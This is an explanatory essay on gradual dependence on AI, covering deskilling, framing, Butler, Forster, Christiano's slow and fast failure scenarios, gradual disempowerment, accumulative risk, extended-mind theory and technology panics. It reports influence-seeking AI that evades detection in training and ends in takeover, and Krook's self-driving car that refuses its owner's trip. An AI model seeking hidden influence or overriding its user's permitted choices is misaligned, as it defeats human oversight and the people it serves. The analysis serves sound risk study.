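# Gradual dependence on AI as a slow-moving risk: how it is described, perceived and reported

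## What gradual dependence on AI means and where the worry came from

Gradual dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) is reliance on AI systems that grows in small steps until doing without them would be hard or costly. Many commentators consider it a distinct risk. They claim that people and institutions hand over one task after another, that each handover looks harmless, and that together the handovers may cause them to lose skill, judgement or control. Others reply that people have always relied on tools, or that AI poses more urgent dangers. A New Zealand newspaper printed a version of the worry in 1863, long before AI existed.

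Suppose a woman answers tenants' letters for a letting agency and has used a spelling checker for years. Then her employer buys a chatbot, and she lets it write first drafts, which she corrects. The drafts are good, so she corrects less. After some months she pastes in the tenant's complaint and asks what the agency should reply. None of these steps is foolish. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool *cognitive offloading*, and writing a shopping list is as good an example of it as using a chatbot.

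If the chatbot went offline for a month, the resulting problems would depend on the kind of dependence that had developed by then.

She may find that she writes slowly and badly, though she used to write well. This is dependence of skill, and the damage is usually called *deskilling*, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. Never acquiring the ability matters as much as losing it, since a younger colleague who joined after the chatbot arrived has never written such a letter alone and has no old skill to recover.

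She may also write as well as ever but not know what to say, such as whether the agency should refund the deposit. A person can come to depend on a system's judgement without any decline in her own abilities, because the system's knowledge has grown beyond what she can check. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave a larger-scale example in *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physical argument that nobody can follow. The humans can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. But if they always refuse what they don't understand, they permanently give up a large range of things the system could do for them, and they give up more as the system improves.

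Emotional dependence is different. Perhaps she used to tell the chatbot about abusive phone calls and misses its reassurance. Some researchers describe heavy use of this sort as an addiction, but others think the label is premature. Neither of the standard diagnostic manuals, the ICD and the DSM, includes such a diagnosis.

The agency itself can depend on AI even if none of its clerks do. They may all still be able to write, decide and cope without it, but if the agency has let half of them go and promised tenants an answer within the hour, it cannot keep that promise without AI. Conversely, a clerk who has forgotten how to write a letter may work for a firm that would manage almost as well without the chatbot.

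### What happens when the tool goes away

Use, reliance and dependence on a chatbot look alike until it is taken away. A worker who merely used it goes back to the old way and loses some convenience. If she relied on it, her work gets slower or worse for a time, but she gets it done. If she depended on it, she cannot do the work to an acceptable standard, or can do it only after a period of relearning, hiring or rebuilding that she or her firm can barely manage.

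The boundaries are matters of degree and depend on how long the outage lasts. An afternoon without the chatbot shows very little, but a year would show whether the old skill comes back.

This removal test measures how hard it would be to stop using AI, not whether anyone should want to. A city copes badly without running water, but few people see that as an argument against plumbing. The test is also disruptive, and becomes more so as dependence deepens, so the firms and people who would learn most from a trial month without the tool have the strongest reasons not to hold one.

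### Slow harm, sudden harm and frames

A *slow-onset risk* is a danger whose harm builds up over months or years, with no single moment of damage. An *acute risk* causes harm in a sudden event that has a date. If a chatbot leaks tenants' bank details, the harm is acute. If a clerk's ability to write fades as she relies on the chatbot, the harm is slow-onset. One story can contain both, because dependence that took years to build may become visible only when the system fails. A reporter could reasonably write about the failure or about the years before it.

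That choice is a matter of framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines the term in a way that communication researchers still use. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient in a text, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes one or more of four things: a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, which presented certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them for atheistic aggression and recommended support for the other side. A single sentence can include more than one of the four.

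A writer can describe the letting agency case in several ways. The problem could be that a worker has lost a skill or that the firm has no fallback. The cause could be the worker's laziness, her employer's cost-cutting or the way the vendor designed the product. The choice of cause determines who is blamed and what remedy is proposed, whether regular practice without the tool, a minimum number of staff or a rule for vendors. Someone who thinks the worker now has better things to do than write letters will not see a problem.

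Such choices can change what people decide even when the facts stay the same. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble. When the same programme was described as certain to leave 400 dead, 22 per cent preferred it. Entman also warns that a frame found in a text does not necessarily influence readers, who have ideas of their own. A count of alarming articles about AI is therefore weak evidence that the public is alarmed.

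### From Butler's letter to Christiano's post

Writers who describe a slow loss have to explain why the people living through it let it happen. Their explanations have changed more over a century and a half than the complaint itself.

*Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in June 1863 as a letter to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, signed "Cellarius". Osborne, in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, identifies the writer as Samuel Butler, who later worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler treats machines, at least half in jest, as a new kingdom of life in which the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, humans stand to lose their supremacy and will become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. They allow this because it is comfortable and profitable. Butler thinks they will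 probably be better off tame than wild, and that continuing to improve the machines serves their interests. He also insists that the dependence is mutual, since the machines would fare as badly or worse without mankind.

Butler then proposes a removal test of his own. He writes that every machine should be destroyed at once, and that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves "that the mischief is already done". Being unable to give up machines shows dependence, but Butler claims servitude. To show that, he would also need to argue that the machines work against the people who cannot give them up, and his own remarks about kind treatment and shared interests suggest the opposite.

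*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) depicts people who live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. They have lost their physical strength and their taste for seeing anything at first hand. They have also lost the knowledge they would need to take charge, because each person understands a small part of the Machine and nobody understands the whole. When respirators, the equipment for visiting the earth's surface, are abolished, almost no one minds, because almost no one still wants to go.

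Forster writes best about the small faults. The music develops a sigh, the bath water begins to stink, and the poetry machine turns out bad rhymes. Residents complain to one committee, which promises to forward the complaint to another. After a while they take the sigh for part of the tune. Only the failure of the beds causes a general outcry, because people cannot get used to going without sleep. The final breakdown astonishes nearly everyone, although the signs had been building up for a long time and one character had read them correctly. The slow-onset harm becomes acute, and the ending is so bad partly because people had long put up with the faults.

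When Asimov's 1958 short story *The Feeling of Power* opens, people have already lost the ability to do arithmetic without computers. A low-grade technician named Myron Aub amazes a general and a congressman by multiplying 17 by 23 on paper, which nobody else remembers is possible. Nobody knows how computers work either, because computers have long been designing other computers. By now no one can see anything to object to, and the president calls computing without a computer "a contradiction in terms". The officials have lost their judgement as well as the skill, and they believe Aub's answers only after their pocket computers agree.

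Asimov complicates the usual moral by making the lost skill easy to recover and its recovery good for no one. The congressman picks up arithmetic in a week. The general wants it so that he can put men, whom he considers more dispensable than computers, inside missiles, and Aub kills himself when he understands this. Complaints about deskilling tend to overlook that a regained ability is worth having only if people do something decent with it.

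Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the worry outside fiction. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that some decisions require human judgement and should be left to humans even if a computer could make them. In his account, institutions choose to adopt computers and reorganise themselves around them. The computers then become indispensable because the older ways of working have gone.

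The complaint became personal in Carr's 2008 Atlantic essay, *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* Carr quotes the computer HAL in the film *2001*, which pleads as an astronaut disconnects its memory, and adds, "I can feel it, too." He feels that he is losing his concentration, whereas Forster's characters mostly did not notice their loss. According to *Googled?*, a summary of the essay in First Things, Carr thinks that other media imitate the web as it comes to dominate, so a person who wants to read in the old way finds less to read. The loss also looks like a gain, because in Carr's account of Google's outlook, people become more productive thinkers the faster they can reach information and extract its gist. The essay's opening evidence is Carr's report on his own mind, and he allows that he may be "just a worrywart".

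*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong that differ from the stock picture of a malicious AI seizing power by surprise. Both assume that engineers have failed at *intent alignment*, which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

In the slow version, the trouble starts because machine learning is much better at raising scores that can be checked soon, which it does by trial and error, than at serving aims nobody can score. It is more useful for reducing reported crime than actual crime, and for persuading people to vote for a candidate than for helping them decide whether they should. Institutions therefore pursue measurable proxies for their goals, and the proxies diverge from those goals as optimisation gets stronger. Companies profit by manipulating customers, for example, and police forces create a false sense of security.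 For some time people notice these failures and patch them. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning and must also be done by trial and error, aimed at another measurable target. By the end, humans have lost any real influence over where their society is going.

He gives more concrete reasons than Butler for why nobody stops it. People do get richer for a while. Well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, because what they see looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. And there may be no "discrete point" at which everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong.

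In the faster version, AI systems that seek influence may come through training undetected, since being useful is a good way to gain influence. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures across many automated systems, and society cannot recover. Christiano doubts that people could withstand this without a large and deliberate effort to reduce their dependence on brittle machines, which might be very expensive. He adds that if people deal well with the small failures, they may never get the medium-sized one that would have served as a warning.

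Even the slow version of this risk may not take very long. In the discussion on LessWrong, a web forum, Christiano granted that the phase in which humans lose control could look brief to an onlooker, and guessed that an outright takeover might follow within about a year. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that the in-between state could last at all. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align the next systems better and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His post is better read as a description of how failure would feel to people living through it than as a forecast of decades of decline.

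Later writers have developed the idea under two names. *Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. *Accumulative risk* is the risk that many smaller AI harms compound into a catastrophe.

### Where the argument divides

There are now three competing positions. The first is that steps that look harmless add up to a serious loss, which will be impossible or very expensive to reverse by the time it is obvious. The second is that depending on tools is a normal part of civilised life, and the present alarm is another technology panic, much like earlier public fears about older inventions. The third is that dependence may well be real, but sudden harms and harms already under way should take priority for attention, money and law.

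Part of this disagreement is about values, which no survey will settle, but it also involves four questions of fact. The first is whether people notice slow risks less readily than sudden ones. If they notice in time, they can stop at reliance, and the first position is much weaker. The second is what the public says it fears from AI, and where dependence ranks among those fears. The third is how journalists report a harm that doesn't happen on a particular date. The fourth is whether governments act on slow harm before something dramatic happens or only afterwards.

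## The case that each harmless step adds up to a serious loss

This argument is strongest when every step makes sense to the person who takes it, and the letting agency example shows how that can happen. The argument does not require anyone to be foolish or greedy.

When AI writes the letters, a reply that used to take the clerk half an hour takes five minutes, and she and her employer both see the saving the same day. She also loses a little practice each time, but nothing alerts her to that loss. Skipping one letter makes no difference to how well she writes, but her writing might get worse after she has skipped a thousand.

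Then checking the chatbot's drafts gets harder. Checking a letter about a disputed deposit takes much the same knowledge as writing one, and she is losing that knowledge. The drafts are also getting better, so the remaining mistakes are rarer and less obvious. She trusts the chatbot because she hasn't found a mistake for months, but she may have missed some.

Meanwhile a rival agency lets its chatbot send letters without review and charges landlords less. The first agency can keep reviewing and lose customers, or it can stop reviewing. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recalls someone telling him that a bank without AI might not survive, because it could not compete with a new bank that used AI for everything. The story doesn't prove that cautious banks fail, and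 Altman has an interest in telling it because he sells AI to banks. But if bankers believe it, they will hand over more work to AI than they otherwise would.

By now the agency has fewer staff, lower fees and no juniors learning the work. To go back, it would have to hire people, train them and raise its prices while its rival did none of these things.

In his 1966 article *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn described how small choices can add up to a serious loss without anyone making a mistake. The railway was the one reliable way in and out of Ithaca, New York, in bad weather, but on most days travellers preferred to drive, fly or take the bus. No single traveller's choice made any real difference to the railway, but together their choices ended its passenger service, which they might well have paid to keep if anyone had asked them.

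Thresholds make the pattern harder to see. Suppose the agency could get through a month without the chatbot as long as two of its five clerks could still write letters unaided. If three clerks lost the skill, the agency would suffer no measurable harm. If a fourth lost it in the same way, the agency could no longer get through the month. A study of any one of the first three clerks would correctly find that her reliance did the agency no harm.

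In the same example, a firm could cheaply prevent the loss by keeping two clerks in practice and accepting some slow letters. So anyone who predicts a serious loss has to explain why firms won't take this precaution. Firms might not see the need for it, or they might see the need but find that rivals who skip it undercut them.

### When institutions stop needing people

A letting agency can lose a skill without much harm to anyone outside it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) applies the argument to whole societies. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and five co-authors published the paper in January 2025 and later presented a version at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

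The argument starts with why large institutions serve people at all. Part of the reason is explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice. The rest is implicit, in that economies, cultures and states could not run without people and so have had to take some account of them. A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs police officers who will shoot. If the officers refuse, they block the policy, even if no law gives them the right to refuse. If machines can do the officers' job, that check disappears without any change in the law.

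Firms make what people will spend their wages on. If AI does more of the work more cheaply, less of the income goes to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. Workers displaced by earlier machines moved to tasks that machines couldn't do, but Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to compete for those tasks too. They allow that people might become richer in absolute terms while their share of spending shrinks, and with it their influence over what the economy produces.

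Culture has depended even more on people, who made the songs, stories and ideologies, passed them on and decided which were good. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write and recommend things, and many people use them for company. Ideas can therefore spread without many people passing them on, and their survival depends much less on whether they are good for people.

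States have relied on their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and comply with everyday rules. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, as in countries where oil revenue frees the government from depending on taxpayers. AI could also replace people in the bureaucracy and the security services, which would make protest less effective and leave fewer people inside the government who might refuse orders.

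People usually use one of these systems to correct another. Voters can get the state to restrain firms, and journalists and artists can turn public opinion against the state. This works badly if all three systems come to rely less on people at the same time. Firms that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and shape the culture. A culture used to AI makes it easier for officials to delegate decisions to it, and a government that depends on revenue from the AI industry hesitates to regulate it. Competition pushes firms and states to rely more on AI, as it did with the letting agency.

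None of this requires an AI system to disobey. In Christiano's slow failure, engineers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if the engineers succeeded, because the operator is often a company or a ministry that has less reason than before to care about people.

The historical premise is only partly right. Being needed gives workers bargaining power only if they can withhold their work. After the Black Death made labour scarce, wages rose in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually bound their peasants more tightly to the land. Slaveholders needed labour and took it by force. Democracies, meanwhile, pay pensions to millions of people whose labour they no longer need. A defender of the paper would reply that pensioners have votes, and that votes matter because working people, taxpayers and soldiers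 support the system that counts them.

The argument therefore depends on whether legal rights would survive once nobody had the bargaining power to defend them. If ordinary people owned shares in AI firms and courts kept enforcing their rights as owners, they could keep much of their influence even after losing their jobs. No country has yet been in this position. The nearest comparison is oil states, which include Norway as well as several autocracies. Norway had a working democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive, although Norway still needs its workers.

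Like Christiano's slow failure, this process might not take very long. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, praised the paper but added in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with the standard scenario of a sudden takeover.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) applies the argument to individual lives rather than institutions. He predicts a "slow and irrevocable decline of human autonomy" even if AI acts in humanity's best interests. He argues that once AI makes better choices than people do about work, money and love, choosing for oneself leads to a worse life and so becomes irrational. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian control over a person's decisions, as happened to the singer Britney Spears from 2008 to 2021. He also imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take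 its owner to her best friend's birthday party because rain has made the roads dangerous.

Krook assumes that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy, but many people would disagree. Many would give up driving for the safety record he cites, in which the driverless-car company Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. His comparison with Spears is also incomplete, because a judge took away her right to refuse, whereas a person who follows good advice can normally ignore it. Krook's answer is deskilling. Someone who has let a machine decide everything for twenty years still has the right to refuse its advice, but may no longer be able to exercise that right.

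### Small harms that end in collapse

Kulveit and his co-authors describe a future in which people could lose their say over factories that still run at full capacity. Nothing would have to break down for this to happen. By contrast, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a gradual process that ends in collapse.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

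She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household appliances, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of global wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and already unstable financial markets crash. People who have learned to distrust everything they read don't believe the official instructions, and governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response. Riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

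A society with working markets and some trust left might have survived the same attack. This is why Kasirzadeh objects to treating manipulation, surveillance and job losses as "social" risks unrelated to existential ones. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which is minor by itself.

Her argument only partly supports the claim that harmless steps add up, because most of her steps aren't harmless. A deepfake or a stolen identity hurts someone immediately. She thinks people overlook how these harms weaken the same society and make one another worse. Dependence matters mainly because it makes the blackout so destructive, since almost everything needs the systems that fail.

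Kasirzadeh also draws the accumulating risk as a zigzag line that rises overall but dips during partial recoveries. A government could deal competently with each year's scandal and still leave the country more fragile than it was ten years earlier. Anyone who looked only at the latest recovery would conclude that things were improving.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but most of those economies recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

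Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She answers that the complexity is real, so a model that includes it is better than a simple story about a rogue machine. She also calls for regulators in each sector to share data, in the way that financial regulators monitor systemic risk. But she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, and until someone can estimate them, nobody can use the hypothesis to judge how close society is to collapse.

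### How commentators join the harmless half to the harmful half

In magazines and interviews, the argument is usually much shorter. A commentator grants that AI is helpful and that nobody intends any harm, but still predicts a loss. For example, the summary at the top of Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* says in one sentence that AI probably won't enslave humanity but could take over many aspects of people's lives.

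Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) describes living through the arrival of machines smarter than people. He writes that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day "for increasingly important tasks". He presents this mostly as an opportunity, but adds that a small flaw multiplied across that many users could do a great deal of harm. He expects people to get used to each advance quickly and then demand the next one, so that "wonders become routine". He says the change seems impossibly steep when people look ahead and flat when they look back.

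Someone worried about dependence could accept nearly all of that description and draw the opposite conclusion. Forster's characters had a problem because they, too, got used to things quickly. Altman and those who worry about dependence agree that people adapt without much fuss, but disagree about whether this means things are going well.

Six weeks later, at the Federal Reserve conference, Altman reassured his audience by saying that teachers had panicked about pocket calculators and then about Google, but schools ended up expecting more of their students. He sounded much less relaxed about how AI could go badly wrong. An article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Sam Altman's worst-case AI scenario may already be here* lists three scenarios: a malicious person using AI, an AI taking over, and AI becoming so embedded in society that people have to rely on systems they don't understand.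 Altman said that people were working to prevent the first two, but according to the article, his remarks on reliance offered no such reassurance.

According to News From The States, an American news site, Altman said that society could drift in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". He mentioned young people who let ChatGPT make emotional, life-altering decisions for them. Even if its advice were far better than a human therapist's, he said, something about collectively living as AI directs "feels bad and dangerous". His concern seems to have lasted, since the notes to *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler podcast episode recorded that October, list accidental persuasion by AI as a greater worry for him than an intentional takeover.

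Entman's four parts show what Altman's July remarks contain and leave out. The problem is clear enough, since people come to live by a machine's advice. Altman is vague about the cause. He says AI becomes embedded and people "collectively" decide to follow it, which makes users responsible and leaves out the companies that design and sell the product. He presents his moral judgement as a feeling and doesn't explain what people would lose if the advice really were better. Krook does explain this, as he thinks running one's own life matters more than running it well. As for a remedy, Altman said OpenAI was studying the problem and trying to understand what to do.

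Others describe the same loss but attribute it to particular causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is a Delphi study, in which researchers questioned 272 experts over several rounds and let them revise their answers. It defines loss of human agency to include people handing key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". One expert imagined everyone delegating decisions to tools owned by two companies, whose owners gain influence as their customers lose the ability to think critically. If that is the cause, competition law might help. Another expert rated developers of general-purpose AI as primarily responsible, because their design choices determine how much autonomy people keep, which suggests a need for rules about design. A third suspected that the loss would come from millions of AI agents interacting in ways nobody intended,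 which leaves no obvious person to blame or restrain. These individual comments don't show what the panel as a whole believed.

When no one is clearly to blame, it is harder to know whom a law should bind. Drawing on Kasirzadeh's distinction, Vredenburgh points out in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that decisive risks, such as nuclear war, come from agents with centralised control over the means of destruction. A treaty can name the governments that hold nuclear weapons, but there is no comparable list for a million firms that each automate their correspondence.

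Testing has the same difficulty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. AI companies typically base their tests of what a model can do on dangers such as sudden loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not on gradual loss of control. A company can check whether its model would help someone make a pathogen, but it could test the model for years without learning that many letting agents had forgotten how to write letters themselves.

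Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies that do not depend on finding a culprit: measuring how much of the economy, culture and government AI runs, requiring human oversight of some decisions, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. But a firm that adopted these measures alone would bear the cost and lose business to its rivals. The measures therefore need a government or an agreement among rivals, and supporters have to win that agreement without a culprit to campaign against.

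Critics suspected Altman's motives even in his optimistic account. James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, broadly shares his enthusiasm for progress but calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and reads the title itself as an attempt to persuade. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanks Altman for publishing his thoughts but accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarizes the essay as claiming that AI is all upside. This is unfair, since Altman says that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that the safety problems still need solving.

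The suspicion also applies to his July warning. The head of an AI company can easily acknowledge a danger that comes from society in general, without malice. The warning may still be right, and Kulveit and his co-authors, who have no chatbot to sell, also describe a process that involves no malice. But the suspicion is a reason to ask about the cause, which the warning leaves out.

### The boiling frog

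Kasirzadeh calls her hypothesis a "boiling frog scenario", and many others use the same image. In the story, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cold water that slowly warms stays there until it dies.

The boiling-frog story goes back to German laboratories in the nineteenth century. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was looking for the location of the soul, heated frogs in water. Frogs whose brains he had removed stayed where they were, while intact frogs tried to escape when the water reached about 25 degrees Celsius. In 1872 Heinzmann reported that intact frogs would also sit still if he warmed the water slowly enough, and in 1875 Fratscher agreed. Goltz had raised the temperature by nearly 4 degrees a minute and Heinzmann by less than 0.2. In the 1880s the American biologist William Sedgwick concluded that this difference explained the conflicting results.

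Modern zoologists reject the boiling-frog story. Victor Hutchison of the University of Oklahoma called it entirely incorrect. When researchers test how much heat frogs can tolerate, they warm the water by about 1 degree a minute, and the frogs become increasingly active and jump out if they can. This is several times faster than Heinzmann's rate, but still gradual. A frog dropped into boiling water is also likely to die before it can jump out, contrary to the story.

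None of this refutes the argument about AI, but the frog provides no evidence for it either, because the argument is about people. Whether people notice slow changes has to be tested on people. More importantly, the image is misleading because someone else heats the frog's water and the frog gains nothing from the warmth, whereas the clerk increased her own reliance on the chatbot because it saved her time. She could also notice what was happening and still stay, because she would lose a job by leaving.

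Goltz's original result is a better comparison than the fable, because his frogs stayed in the water after losing the brains they would have used to judge it. The deepest worry about handing judgement to AI is that people might lose the ability to tell whether they had handed over too much. Asimov's officials had lost that ability when they checked Aub's arithmetic on their pocket computers.

### The premises the case needs

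The conclusion rests on three premises: the effects of each step accumulate, people don't notice in time, and the result is hard to reverse. If all three are necessary, moderate doubts about each combine into much greater doubt about the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the whole case about a 34 per cent chance. That is still a very high probability for an outcome as bad as permanent disempowerment.

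Small losses add up only if gains elsewhere don't offset them. In Altman's calculator story the gains arguably did, since students who spent less time on arithmetic could learn calculus. The clerk might likewise spend her free hours visiting tenants and become better at her job than before. Showing a net loss would require counting what people learn as well as what they forget, and looking for thresholds, such as the point at which the agency has only two competent clerks left.

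The case for a serious loss does not always depend on people failing to notice it. It does when an individual loses a skill, because a clerk who saw her writing decline and minded could write a few letters a week by hand. But a manager may understand exactly what her firm is losing and automate anyway, because her rivals have. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would still hold if everyone noticed the loss, as long as anyone who stopped alone would lose out to competitors.

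A person could reverse the loss more easily than an agency or a society could. Asimov's congressman learned arithmetic in a week, and a clerk who once wrote good letters could probably do so again after a few bad months. An agency would find it harder if no other agency had trained a junior for ten years, because it would have nobody to hire. A society would be worse off still if its citizens had lost the bargaining power they needed to demand a reversal. But the evidence is thinner for the larger losses, because researchers can measure what happens when a hundred clerks lose a chatbot for a month but can't run the same experiment on a state.

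## The case that dependence is ordinary and the alarm is familiar

People who hold this view can accept the whole story of the letting agency and still see nothing wrong with it. The clerk already depends on a power company, a bank and the farmers who grow her food. She couldn't replace any of them within a month, and she would be poorer if she spent her evenings learning to do their work herself. Societies grew rich largely because most people stopped doing most things for themselves. People who take this view therefore find her dependence on a chatbot no more alarming than her dependence on electricity.

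Some philosophers go further and count tools as part of the mind. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has a poor memory, so he looks up the address in the notebook where he writes down whatever he learns. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. According to *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, they conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

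Their test is the parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes. Something outside the head is part of the thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking inside the head. By that standard the clerk may have lost nothing, because the skill of writing letters now belongs to her and the chatbot together. Clark thinks this is normal for our species. *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency* quotes his remark that humans use instruments, media and notations to complement their basic abilities more than any other creature does.

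But a chatbot is not much like Otto's notebook, because it composes replies that the clerk has never thought of, whereas Otto wrote the address down himself. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) coined the word "midtended" for this sort of work, which falls between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend her mind into her tools.

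Otto also owns his notebook, whereas a company runs the clerk's chatbot and can alter it, raise its price or withdraw it. If the chatbot really is part of her mind, the company has more power over her than an ordinary supplier would. So the theory makes dependence look more natural but losing the tool look worse, since a thief who took Otto's notebook would be taking part of his memory. Clark also does not claim that every tool is good for its user. In an interview for Dropbox's company blog, he said he was keen to understand better why some technologies are "mind-enhancing" and others are not.

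### Writing, calculators and radio

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory. Thamus objects that it will make learners forgetful, because they will trust written characters "and not remember of themselves". *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* quotes the passage and points out that hardly anyone complains about writing today.

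Thamus was probably right that people would remember less. Few people today can recite a long poem, and fewer need to, because books hold far more than anyone could memorise. He was wrong to think this loss would outweigh the gain. But he also feared that readers would seem wise without being wise, and that fear is easier to defend today.

When pocket calculators reached schools in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that pupils would never learn arithmetic. In a 1986 review of 79 studies, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils could improve theirs. The exception was fourth grade, when children are about nine or ten, where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back.

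This is a good precedent for the sceptics, but the schools went on teaching arithmetic by hand, whereas nobody at the letting agency gives the clerk exercises to do unaided. *The extended hollowed mind* also argues that the comparison with calculators works when a tool carries out a fixed procedure or looks something up, but misleads when the tool takes over synthesis, argument and evaluation. The clerk has to decide which sum to do on a calculator, but can ask a chatbot whether to refund the deposit.

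So many inventions have caused similar alarm that the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) set out to explain the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. The title refers to Sisyphus, who was condemned in Greek myth to keep pushing a boulder up a hill because it always rolled back down. Orben begins with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared them to alcoholics. Orben remarks that many parents today would be very happy for their children to listen to radio plays instead of using their phones.

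In her account, a panic starts when many people take up a technology and commentators treat it as a force that changes everyone in the same way and that society can do little to control. They link it to a problem people already worry about. In the 1950s, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency.

Politicians then join in, because standing up for children against an industry wins good headlines and is easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools. They ask scientists to find answers, which brings the scientists funding and prestige.

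The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they more or less start again with each new one. They first ask whether the technology harms children, as though all children used it alike. Later they find that the effect depends on the child, the content and the reason for using it, which is roughly what earlier researchers found about the previous technology. By the time their work could guide a law, the public is worried about a newer technology.

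Some of the worry about AI fits this pattern. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* points to the "privacy panic cycles" that accompanied technologies from early portable cameras to drones, and suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade in the same way. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* mainly finds that people with personal experience of a technology are less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young. In surveys, most of the fear of depending on AI is about what might happen rather than what already has.

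Yet Orben's history doesn't show that the earlier alarms were false. She writes that evidence did not settle the worries about radio, comics or television, and that society moved on to the next thing. People can also stop worrying about a real harm because they have got used to it, as Forster's characters did with the sigh in the music. And lists of past panics tend to leave out the alarms that turned out to be right, such as some doctors' warnings about leaded petrol in the 1920s. A run of false alarms is a good reason to be sceptical of a new alarm at first, but someone still has to look at the evidence for it.

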